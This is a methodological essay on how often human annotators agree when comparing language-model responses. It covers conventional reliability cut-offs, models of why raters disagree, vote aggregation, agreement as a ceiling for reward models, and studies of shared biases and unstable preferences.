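Overall agreement was 72.4%, but that average depends on the mix of pairs. Agreement was 54% for pairs under 5 points apart and 80% for the others. It was also lower when both slides came from the same model working in two different ways (65.1%) than for the remaining pairs (75.3%).

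Agreement between two people probably rises with the gap as well, since two people should usually notice a difference that a person and a model both notice. The study can't confirm this, because splitting the 154 overlapping pairs into four bands would leave fewer than 40 per band on average.

### Topic and expertise

The study of 5,651 report pairs is large enough to compare topics. Fleiss' kappa, with the approximate raw agreement it converts to in parentheses, was 0.503 (75%) for law and regulation and 0.476 (74%) for science and technology, but only 0.371 (69%) for daily life and 0.348 (67%) for the arts.

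*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* attributes the pattern to how far readers can verify the claims in each field. That makes sense, since a report on a regulation can be wrong about what the regulation requires, while judging a report on a painter depends more on taste. But the quality gap between the two reports could also differ by topic. If the two were equally good more often on the arts than on law, agreement would be lower for the arts even if readers' tastes were no more varied. Agreement ranges over 8 points across these topics, less than half the range from changing the systems.

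These figures offer little support for the idea that experts agree more than other people. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and hired labelers 72%. The experts who read research reports agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did, although they judged much longer texts and had no easy pairs.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tried to isolate expertise by changing who received which questions. In one setup, four experts chose questions close to their own field. In another, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Only one expert judged each report, so these setups can't measure agreement between experts. The expert's preference matched an automated judge's overall score 65.0% of the time in the first setup and 57.3% in the second.

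With only 60 and 75 report pairs, that difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up points the same way. The researchers showed experts 151 passages where they and the automated judge had disagreed about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. Experts who had written the question were less likely to adopt the judge's answer and more likely to call the disagreement subjective. People who know a subject very well may have firmer and more particular ideas about what a report should contain, which could make them agree less with each other. Testing this would require two people with equally deep knowledge of the same narrow question, who may be hard to find.

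### What annotators are asked to judge

A single ranking combines several qualities, and people weigh them differently. The five experts were told to rank reports by their own preferences. In the later setups they also scored each report for relevance, coverage and citations, so the researchers could compare these scores with the rankings. One expert's rankings were closest to that expert's own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. These two experts could agree that report A has better citations and report B covers more, but still rank them in opposite orders.

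When responses have different strengths, researchers can settle the choice by telling raters which quality comes first. OpenAI's summary project gave labelers a list of six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, but told them there were no hard and fast rules for trading them off.

Fan and colleagues asked annotators to judge how a slide looked and how easy it was to edit, but gave neither priority. The two often conflicted. One way of building the slides usually produced better-looking results but almost never used PowerPoint's own connectors, the lines that stay attached to a box when it moves. Someone who pictures presenting the slide would therefore prefer a different version from someone who pictures revising it. This may be one reason agreement was only 59.1%. None of these studies changed only the criterion, so they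 don't show how much a clearer one would raise agreement.

It may also matter whether annotators compare responses directly or score them separately. When the automated judge scored the same slides separately three times, the scores for a slide had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between two slides' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points. Scores this noisy would put two slides in the wrong order about a third of the time if one deserved 2 points more than the other, but only about 2% of the time if it deserved 10 points more.

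People's scores vary too, but there is little evidence on how much direct comparison improves their agreement on long responses. This is partly because studies that collect separate scores, such as LongWebBench, often report correlations instead of a share of matching pairs.

### Whether 0.7 to 0.8 is typical, and whether agreement is falling

Of the ten raw figures in the table that are comparable or might be, six are between 70% and 80%, three are lower and one is higher. Agreement of 70% to 80% is therefore common, but the evidence is weaker than six independent results would be, because four of the six figures come from two OpenAI projects with overlapping teams and similar methods. When experts judge long reports, it seems reasonable to expect about 70% agreement if the pairs are fairly close in quality and ties aren't allowed. Figures of 55% or 84% don't necessarily mean that the annotators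 were careless or exceptional.

The published figures may also be higher than is typical, since a team with poor agreement has less reason to report it. In the list of deep-research benchmarks, DeepResearch-ReportEval used human preferences to check its automated scores but has no figure for human agreement, so readers can't tell whether agreement was good.

The figures of 73% and 77% from 2020 and 55% and 59% from 2026 don't establish a decline in agreement, because the models, the task and the tie rules all changed. The early labelers compared summaries of a few dozen words, while the later experts compared long reports. The largest of the recent studies, which had no easy pairs, reported 71.4% agreement, almost the same as the 72% among OpenAI's labelers in 2020.

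Agreement can rise or fall as models improve. It should rise when a developer tests a new model against a much older one, because progress widens the gap in quality. It should fall when competing models reach about the same quality, or when a developer compares several responses from one model, as often happens in RLHF. The deep-research experts agreed about as often on the best two systems (55.3%) as on all six (55.0%), which suggests that similarity between responses matters more than how good they are, but there were too few comparisons to be confident about this.

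A direct test would be to give the same annotators pairs from successive generations of models, mixed with a fixed set of old pairs. If agreement fell only on the new pairs, the responses would be the likely cause. If it fell on both, the annotators or their instructions had probably changed. In its summary project, OpenAI similarly included comparisons between one early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. It tracked how often labelers preferred each side, and this stayed roughly constant. The same control pairs could also be used to track agreement.

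## Is agreement of 0.7 to 0.8 reliable?

If two annotators agree on 70% to 80% of response pairs, one person's judgement about one pair isn't very reliable. But thousands of such judgements can be good enough to train a reward model, or to rank models that differ clearly in quality. A single cut-off can't cover both cases, and the cut-offs people usually quote are meant for other statistics.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

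Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and introduced the names to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

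Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" don't fit raw agreement. Raw agreement of 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4 to 0.6, so agreement that looks "substantial" is "moderate" at best.

The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha emerged in content analysis (Krippendorff 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*), where researchers sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories and draw conclusions directly from the results. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, recommended content analysts' methods to computational linguists. She reported that content analysts generally consider values above 0.8 good and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. She also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. His table of sample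 sizes, described in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, covers minimums of 0.667, 0.8 and 0.9, so he doesn't insist on a single minimum either.

Krippendorff wanted high values because, he argued, it is often impossible to find an association between two variables if both have a kappa below 0.7. Low reliability shrinks the correlation that researchers observe. According to a formula published by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.4, the observed correlation is only 0.2. But a developer who trains a reward model isn't usually looking for a correlation between two annotated variables, so Krippendorff's reason doesn't directly apply.

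The use of 0.7 as a pass mark comes from Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use for tests and questionnaires. They usually credit the number to textbooks by Jum Nunnally. Alpha estimates the reliability of a total score over many questions, and it depends on how many questions there are and how strongly the answers correlate (Cortina, 1993). Ten questions with an average correlation of only 0.19 give an alpha of 0.70. Pairwise agreement describes single judgements, so a pass mark for total scores doesn't apply to it. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) traced four such rules to their alleged sources and found them only partly true.

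The table shows how much raw agreement each cut-off would require if annotators use two labels equally often and can't call a tie.

| Cut-off | Statistic | Raw agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, "moderate" from 0.41 | Kappa | 0.71 |
| Landis and Koch, "substantial" from 0.61 | Kappa | 0.81 |
| Krippendorff, tentative conclusions from 0.667 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff, good reliability from 0.8 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.90 |
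| Nunnally, 0.7 | Cronbach's alpha, for a total score | No equivalent |

Most studies of people comparing model responses would therefore fall short of even Krippendorff's lower cut-off.

### Arguments for and against a fixed cut-off

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that such cut-offs are too strict for modern annotation. The cut-offs suited a time when two graduate students annotated a balanced set of examples using detailed guidelines. Crowd workers with varied backgrounds now do most of this work, often on subjective questions. Chance-corrected agreement is 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online discussions are toxic and typically 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. With two equally common labels, 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to raw agreement of 0.65 to 0.75, close to what studies of model responses report.

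Agreement in their own data depended on who the annotators were. People in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest used the same platform and form to judge which emotions faces expressed in the same videos. For "love", kappa was between 0.54 and 0.67 in every city. For "contemplation", it was 0.745 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City, so a cut-off of 0.6 would accept only the labels from Kuala Lumpur. Agreement within cities also didn't guarantee agreement between them. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between people from the two cities.

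The result can also depend on which members of a group the researchers compare. Artstein gives figures from a study in which five annotators judged whether computer-generated sentences expressed the intended meaning. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for all five, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 for pairs of annotators. If the researchers had hired only two, they could have reported good reliability or missed the lower cut-off, depending on which two they hired.

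Reidsma and Carletta object to cut-offs for a different reason. In their experiments, as Artstein describes them, machine learning succeeded despite many errors in the training data when the errors were spread evenly, and failed with fewer errors when they were concentrated in harmful places. High agreement would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for successful training. Artstein replies that the errors were artificial, so the experiments show only that this is possible in theory. His point is fair, but the possibility is enough to show that no agreement figure can guarantee useful training data.

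James adds that not all researchers accept the usual thresholds. He cites Klie and colleagues, who reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many papers reported kappa-like coefficients without accounting for unbalanced labels, sample size or the annotators' expertise. Comparing such a coefficient with a threshold makes the result look more precise than it is.

There are still reasons to keep some convention. A team that repeatedly tests and revises its instructions needs to know when to stop. If it sets a target in advance, it can't declare that whatever agreement it got was good enough. Carletta noted that one group of researchers had described their agreement only as reasonable. Artstein finds the consensus around 0.8 sensible, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances, although he wants separate figures for different parts of the data. Wong and colleagues want researchers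 to keep measuring chance-corrected agreement. They point out that it was never reported for several widely used datasets, including ImageNet, and they blame the rigid scale for the decline in reporting.

One alternative to a fixed cut-off is to have trusted annotators repeat a random part of the work, then compare kappa within each group with kappa between the groups. For "awe", kappa was 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, below all the usual cut-offs, and 0.08 between the cities. Dividing the between-city kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-city kappas gives 0.69. This suggests that individual judgements of awe were very noisy, but the average judgements in the two cities were fairly similar.

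For preference data, comparing agreement within and between groups of raters seems more informative than a cut-off. Suppose crowd workers have a kappa of 0.4 among themselves, experts have 0.4 among themselves, and the two groups have 0.4 with each other. The low agreement is then probably due to the responses or the task, and hiring more experts wouldn't raise it.

### Two explanations for the same agreement

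What agreement of 0.7 to 0.8 implies about one judgement depends on why people disagree. In the simplest model, every response pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently picks it with the same probability, a. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so pairwise agreement is

p = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2p − 1))/2.

Agreement of 0.70 means that each annotator is right 82% of the time, and agreement of 0.80 means 89%. Annotators are right more often than they agree because a single mistake by either person causes a disagreement. A majority vote of three annotators is right even more often, 91% of the time at an agreement of 0.70 and 96% at 0.80.

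Suppose instead that 40% of the response pairs are obvious, so everyone gives the same answer, and the other 60% are so close that people effectively choose at random. Two annotators agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the close ones, so agreement is again 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. But voting doesn't help with the close pairs, because the majority choice would still be arbitrary whether there were three annotators or 101.

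Three votes per response pair aren't enough to tell which model of disagreement is correct. If the votes are unanimous, all three annotator pairs agree, and if they split two to one, only one of the three does. Average agreement of 0.70 therefore means that 55% of response pairs are unanimous, whatever causes the disagreements. Five votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the models predict different proportions of each.

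| How five annotators split | Independent errors | Obvious pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 36% | 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 19% |
| 3 to 2 | 23% | 38% |

The frequency of four-to-one splits differs most between the models, because under independent errors one person often misjudges a pair that everyone else gets right. Counting these splits would usually distinguish the models with a few dozen response pairs, while using only the share of unanimous pairs would take more than 300. Four votes per pair can also distinguish the models, but the differences are smaller.

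Real data probably fall somewhere between the two. In OpenAI's summary project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. That range doesn't fit a single error rate for all pairs, but it suggests that even the hardest comparisons weren't pure coin tosses. Artstein recommends using several annotators because, with only two, a disagreement over a difficult item looks the same as a simple mistake. He describes a study in which 18 people annotated the same text, and their systematic disagreements revealed many more ambiguous items than they had marked as ambiguous. Few preference datasets have several judgements per pair, so it is usually impossible to tell how much of the disagreement more votes would resolve.

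### The reliability of combined judgements

Researchers who combine several judgements often report only how well the individual judgements agree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that they should also report the reliability of the combined result. Researchers can measure this directly by having two separate groups of k people judge the same items, combining the judgements within each group, and calculating chance-corrected agreement between the two sets of results.

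Wong and Paritosh compared the reliability of single and averaged ratings using WordSim-353, a dataset in which people rate how similar two words are. They collected two sets of 13 ratings for each of the 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings but 0.940 for averages of 13. A dataset whose single ratings have mediocre reliability can therefore be highly reproducible if people use only the averages.

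The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this increase without a second group. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

rₖ = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Putting 0.574 and 13 into the formula gives 0.946, close to the measured 0.940. Wong and Paritosh found that the formula predicted their results well even when they estimated r from two ratings per word pair. A team can therefore collect two judgements per item in a pilot study and work out how many more it needs.

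For preferences without ties, the reliability of a single vote, r, is the chance-corrected agreement, 2p − 1, where p is the pairwise agreement. Raising the reliability to 0.8 takes six votes per pair if pairwise agreement is 0.70, four if it is 0.75 and three if it is 0.80. These figures apply to the average of the votes, which is the share of annotators who chose the left response. Most teams instead reduce the votes to a majority label, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that gives the reliability of a majority vote from that of single votes.

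The two models of disagreement show why that is difficult. The next table shows how often two separate groups would reach the same majority label, assuming pairwise agreement of 0.70.

| Votes per pair | Reliability of the vote share, both models | Same majority label, independent errors | Same majority label, obvious pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 84% | 70% |
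| 5 | 0.77 | 91% | 70% |
| 9 | 0.86 | 97% | 70% |

When two responses are so close that each vote is like a coin toss, extra votes make the vote share more reproducible but not the majority label. Nine people vote nine to nil on an obvious pair and usually split near the middle on a close one, and another nine would do much the same. The vote counts are therefore a reliable way to identify close pairs, which the majority label alone can't do. A team that pays for several votes per pair has good reason to publish the counts.

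Majority voting also gives every annotator equal weight. Artstein describes statistical models that estimate each annotator's typical errors and use those estimates to infer the correct labels. These models can outperform a simple vote when there are many judgements per item, but he says it isn't clear whether the results are as good as labels from trained annotators.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability for both single and combined judgements, because some readers may be uneasy about raising it with extra ratings when clearer guidelines might do the same. They leave open whether the Landis and Koch scale should apply to combined judgements. There is little reason to think it should, since almost any task with some real agreement could reach "almost perfect" with enough raters.

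### Whether human agreement is a ceiling for models

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models. However, a model could predict people's choices better than other people do, because when two people disagree, one of them has often made a random mistake, and a model doesn't have to make them.

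Suppose a share s of annotators prefer the more popular response in a pair, where s is at least one half. Two annotators agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². A model that always picks the more popular response matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability s. The model's advantage is

s − s² − (1 − s)² = (1 − s)(2s − 1),

which is never negative. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, two people agree 68% of the time, while the model matches a person 80% of the time. The advantage is zero only if everyone agrees or opinion is evenly split. The best possible model therefore never matches individual annotators less often than they match each other, and it usually matches them more often.

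The match with individual annotators still has a limit, but it is generally higher than the agreement between them. If pairwise agreement is 0.70, the limit is between 70% and 82%, and if agreement is 0.80, it is between 80% and 89%. The lower end applies when every pair is either obvious or a coin toss, and the upper end when annotators make independent errors at a single rate.

The limit also depends on whether researchers compare the model with one annotator or with a majority. This table again assumes agreement of 0.70, and the majority comes from three people whose votes neither the model nor the other annotator has seen.

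| Compared with | Independent errors: another annotator | Independent errors: best model | Coin tosses: another annotator | Coin tosses: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 76% | 91% | 70% | 70% |

For the experts who compared research reports, the limit on how often a model can match one expert is between 71% and 83%. A model that always gave the three experts' majority label would match them about 86% of the time, but a model that has to predict new votes can't do that well. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if opinion were evenly split on every pair that wasn't unanimous. A developer who treated 71.4% as the limit might stop improving a reward model that could still gain up to 11 points.

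Other published claims about ceilings are compatible with these limits. Wong and colleagues say that kappa between two groups of annotators can't exceed the higher of the kappas within the groups. Their approximate formula gives a stricter limit, the geometric mean of those two kappas. An automated judge that always gives the same answer to the same question is like a group with an internal kappa of 1. If the human annotators have a kappa of 0.40, the formula limits their kappa with the judge to √(0.40 × 1) = 0.63, which corresponds to raw agreement of 82%, the same as the limit under independent errors. Wong and colleagues also say that accuracy can't reach 100% when the reference labels are unreliable, which is consistent with the 91% limit for majority labels in the table.

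James reports that Richie and colleagues reject the idea that agreement between raters sets a hard limit on performance. He adds that language models can match or exceed human reliability on some measures of text quality. The best automated judge in the HREF benchmark scored slightly higher than people, perhaps only because it was more consistent.

All these limits assume that a model gives the same answer regardless of who is asking. If half of the annotators always prefer short responses and the other half always prefer long ones, such a model would match only half of their choices when the responses differ mainly in length. A model adjusted to each annotator's taste could match nearly all of their choices. The limit would then depend on how consistent each annotator is over time, which agreement between annotators doesn't measure.

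### One pair, a training set or a ranking

Agreement of 0.7 to 0.8 isn't enough for a decision about a particular response pair. Even if raters make errors independently, a single judgement is wrong 11% to 18% of the time. This matters to someone building a test for automated judges, for example, because each wrong label penalises a judge for a correct answer.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015), an article in a nursing journal, similarly criticises the advice that a test measures individuals precisely if its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. It says researchers need to consider the standard error of measurement instead. For a preference label, the equivalent of the standard error is the probability that the label is wrong.

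That probability depends on how the votes split. If agreement is 0.70 and errors are independent, a unanimous vote of three is right 99% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 82% of the time, no more often than a single annotator. If instead some pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, all two-to-one votes are arbitrary, and so are 27% of unanimous ones. It therefore makes sense to collect more votes when three people disagree, and to mark the pair as too close to call if they remain split. Deleting every disputed pair would make the test easier and make automated judges look better than they are.

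Lower agreement is less of a problem for training a reward model, because the model learns from many pairs. If 18% of labels are wrong but the mistakes are spread evenly, the better kind of response still wins most of its comparisons. The reward model can learn to prefer it, although it will need more data and be less certain about each pair. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response don't cancel out, and annotators who share such a bias may agree more often.

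Requiring a minimum level of agreement could make training data worse, because a team could meet the requirement by adding obvious pairs, which a reward model learns little from. For training, it is more useful to check whether the reward model's accuracy on new pairs keeps improving as the team adds data than whether agreement reaches 0.8.

A ranking of models also relies on many judgements. Suppose model X gives the better response to 60% of prompts and model Y to the rest. If annotators are right 82% of the time and their mistakes don't favour either model, X wins about 56% of the judgements. The mistakes reduce its lead over an even split from 10 points to about 6, but they don't reverse the order. Researchers need about 240 prompts, with one judgement each, for a 95% interval around the expected result to exclude a tie. They would need about 160 at an agreement of 0.80, and about 90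 if annotators never made mistakes.

If new prompts are cheap, money is better spent on more prompts than on more votes per prompt. With 900 judgements, X's expected lead is 3.8 standard errors above zero if each of 900 prompts gets one vote, but only 2.9 if each of 300 prompts gets three votes and the majority decides. Even with perfect labels for 300 prompts, it would be only 3.5.

In a study by Fan and colleagues, annotators agreed only 59.1% of the time about rebuilt diagrams, but the ranking of ten systems based on all 4,270 human judgements correlated at 0.958 with the systems' average scores from an automated judge. Each system took part in about 850 of the comparisons, enough for much of the noise to cancel out.

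The systems also differed widely, with average scores from 61.0 to 77.4 out of 100, and large differences make a high correlation easier to achieve. Three of the ten had average scores between 66.1 and 66.4, and the correlation is weak evidence that the ranking puts those three in the right order. Detecting small differences takes far more data. If one model is better on only 51% of prompts and agreement is 0.70, separating the two models by the same standard takes about 24,000 prompts with one judgement each.

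## What does agreement show about whether the judgements are valid?

Two annotators agree more often than chance when something influences both their judgements in the same way. That may be the quality of the responses, but it may also be their length, a rule the annotators worked out between themselves, or a mistake neither can spot. The agreement figure does not show which. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because people can want different things from the same answer.

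### Shared tastes and shared mistakes

Agreement can fall even as judgements become more accurate. Suppose two annotators each independently pick the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of quality. They agree on 82% of response pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), but if the longer response is better only half the time, each annotator picks the better one only half the time. Now suppose that training stops them judging by length, and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time. Agreement falls to 68%, and a team that tracks only agreement will think the training made the judgements worse.

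Adding votes doesn't correct a bias that all the annotators share. The majority of three such annotators picks the longer response 97% of the time. The independent-error model converts agreement of 0.70 into 82% accuracy by assuming that annotators' mistakes are unrelated, so it would badly overestimate how often these annotators are right.

A confident tone could have the same effect as length, if most people assume that an answer without caveats is better informed. The effect of flattery depends on who is being flattered. An answer that praises a political opinion may please annotators who hold that opinion and annoy those who don't, so flattery could raise agreement in a like-minded group and lower it in a mixed one. Someone reading another person's conversation may also dislike flattery that the user would have enjoyed.

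Not every dataset shows a preference for longer responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people compare responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and found that preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. They caution that people may still prefer longer answers in general. The responses were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for padding. The equal averages could also result from opposite preferences on different prompts, such as for longer explanations but shorter factual answers.

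A controlled test would change one thing at a time. Annotators would compare two versions of an answer with the same facts, one of which is padded, sounds more confident or opens with a compliment. Only that change could then explain a consistent preference.

Annotators can also agree because they all miss the same error. Suppose that in 20% of response pairs, the better-written answer contains a mistake that only a specialist would notice, and every annotator chooses that answer. If agreement is 100% on those pairs and 70% on the rest, the overall figure is 76%, higher than it would be without the errors. But if the annotators are right on 82% of the remaining pairs, they are right on only about 66% of all pairs.

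*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from SummEval, a collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries. Crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well with one another, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated, so they can't both have measured the same quality. Many researchers trust the experts, but that trust has to be based on what the experts know, since the members of both groups agreed with one another.

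*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes Anthropic's finding that its researchers agreed poorly with the crowd workers who supplied its preference data, and that agreement with the researchers wasn't a reliable indicator of how good the conversations were. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing annotators mainly by how closely they agree with the people who hire them.

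### Rules that only one group shares

Teams often raise agreement by discussing disputed cases and settling on a rule for each. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which each country's courts build on their own precedents and so drift apart from those of other countries. To test whether annotation rules drift the same way, they formed six groups of two researchers. Each group scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The groups started from the same one-sentence definitions and wrote their own guidelines.

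The two members of each group scored 50 replies separately, calculated a weighted kappa for each quality, and discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes. Groups 1 and 2 then scored the same 50 replies again in a new order, and repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four groups went on to new replies, and none of them reached 0.7. The repeated scoring therefore seems to have improved agreement, though some of the gain must have come from raters remembering what they had just agreed on. When Groups 1 and 2 moved on to new replies, their agreement dropped, and they needed further discussion to recover it.

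Agreement was generally higher within these two groups than between them, and the recorded discussions show why. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 counted sentences and checked whether the facts were correct. For humanlikeness, Group 1 decided to ignore appropriateness, and Group 2 considered grammatical errors. Appropriateness caused less trouble because every group independently took it to mean that the reply made sense in context.

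The researchers then gave each group's guidelines to crowd workers, who scored 400 replies. The table shows kappas for the workers who used the guidelines of Groups 1 and 2. The last row adjusts the kappa between the groups for noise within each group, as Wong and colleagues did for cities. A value near 1 means the groups differ no more than this noise would explain.

| Crowd workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
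|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Adjusted for noise within groups | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The groups clearly diverged only on humanlikeness. On information content, even workers who shared guidelines agreed so little that they had almost no common rule from which another group could diverge.

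The results for the other four groups support the same conclusion. The researchers in Groups 3 and 6 judged humanlikeness without looking at the conversation, so a reply that copied an earlier line could score highly. Groups 4 and 5 gave such replies low scores. If the written guidelines had conveyed this difference to the crowd workers, workers would have agreed more when their guidelines came from groups with the same approach, but the average kappa was about 0.22 either way. Much of what the researchers had agreed on in discussion apparently didn't reach the workers.

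The annotators who wrote the guidelines had all co-written the paper, they scored replies individually instead of ranking them, and they started from deliberately vague definitions. Teams with fuller definitions might diverge less. Still, instructions to rank by "helpfulness" are similarly vague, and two teams could interpret them in opposite ways while each reports agreement of 0.85 among its own raters.

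### Whether annotators had a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should ask whether people have preferences before asking how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were hardly related. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

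Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two collections of training data with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of items that the same person had scored, near-identical ones in PRISM and similar ones in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

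The cut-off largely determines these percentages. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whether people's scores are steady or erratic. The standard deviation itself is more informative. With shifts that large, someone who scores two responses on two occasions has only a 62% chance of putting them in the same order both times if they deserve scores 10 points apart, but a 96% chance if they deserve scores 30 points apart. Rankings may be steadier than this, because the annotator sees the responses together, so a generous mood raises both scores.

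The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine. But only 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent overall, so the half of the annotators with rates of at least 56.4% can account for at most 241 pairs. Many of the individual rates are probably based on very few pairs.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% includes pairs of prompts that people should score differently. It comes from 100 people's scores for only seven pairs, and in four of them the researchers themselves considered one prompt worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In the other three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different wording. For these, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for help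 overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

On the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of comparisons put the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. (The paper places another 65.1%, or 255 comparisons, in a category for differences of 16 to 30 points. That is more than the 240 differences of at least 15 points that it counts across all seven pairs, so one of the counts must be wrong or use another definition.)

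### The 44 repeated cases

To rule out any effect of wording, the researchers narrowed the 136 inconsistent cases in PRISM to 44 in which the same person had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt from the same model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then judged what explained each inconsistency, based on the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether there were competing ways to judge the response, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

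| What the exchange was about | Cases | No real preference | Constructed on the spot | Misread or confused | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

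One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as a case of no real preference, because they couldn't think of one that would produce such scores. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive, so the researchers concluded that the annotator had constructed a judgement each time. A response that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1, and the 47 suggests that the annotator hadn't read it.

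The paper cites the strong link between content and classification as support for its categories, but some of that link comes from the classification method, which used content as a criterion. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently and that they can't observe what annotators were thinking.

They also selected the 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% with no real preference is a share of inconsistent cases, not an estimate of how common such judgements are in PRISM as a whole. Greetings are probably overrepresented too, since people type "Hello" more often than they repeat a question about ethics. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, which is weak support for the paper's claim that these problems are common in the judgements that matter most for values.

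Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract survey question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The worry therefore applies mainly to close pairs and to vague or contested criteria.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms annotators by how inconsistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes labels more lenient instead of adding noise that averages out.

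The limits of the scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who scores every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering would then remove some annotators mainly because they give moderate scores. It would help to know how many labels change when the same number of annotators are removed at random. The 18.6% also doesn't show that the new labels are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

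Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators are not just careless, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and age, politics and other traits explain little of who is inconsistent. They also argue that statistical models that allow for noisy annotators are not enough, because a single noise term treats a judgement with no preference behind it like one that depends on wording. In their view, researchers should discard the first kind but could improve the second with a better question. This seems right in principle, but it requires telling the two kinds apart, and the researchers concede that the two can look identical in the data.

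### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

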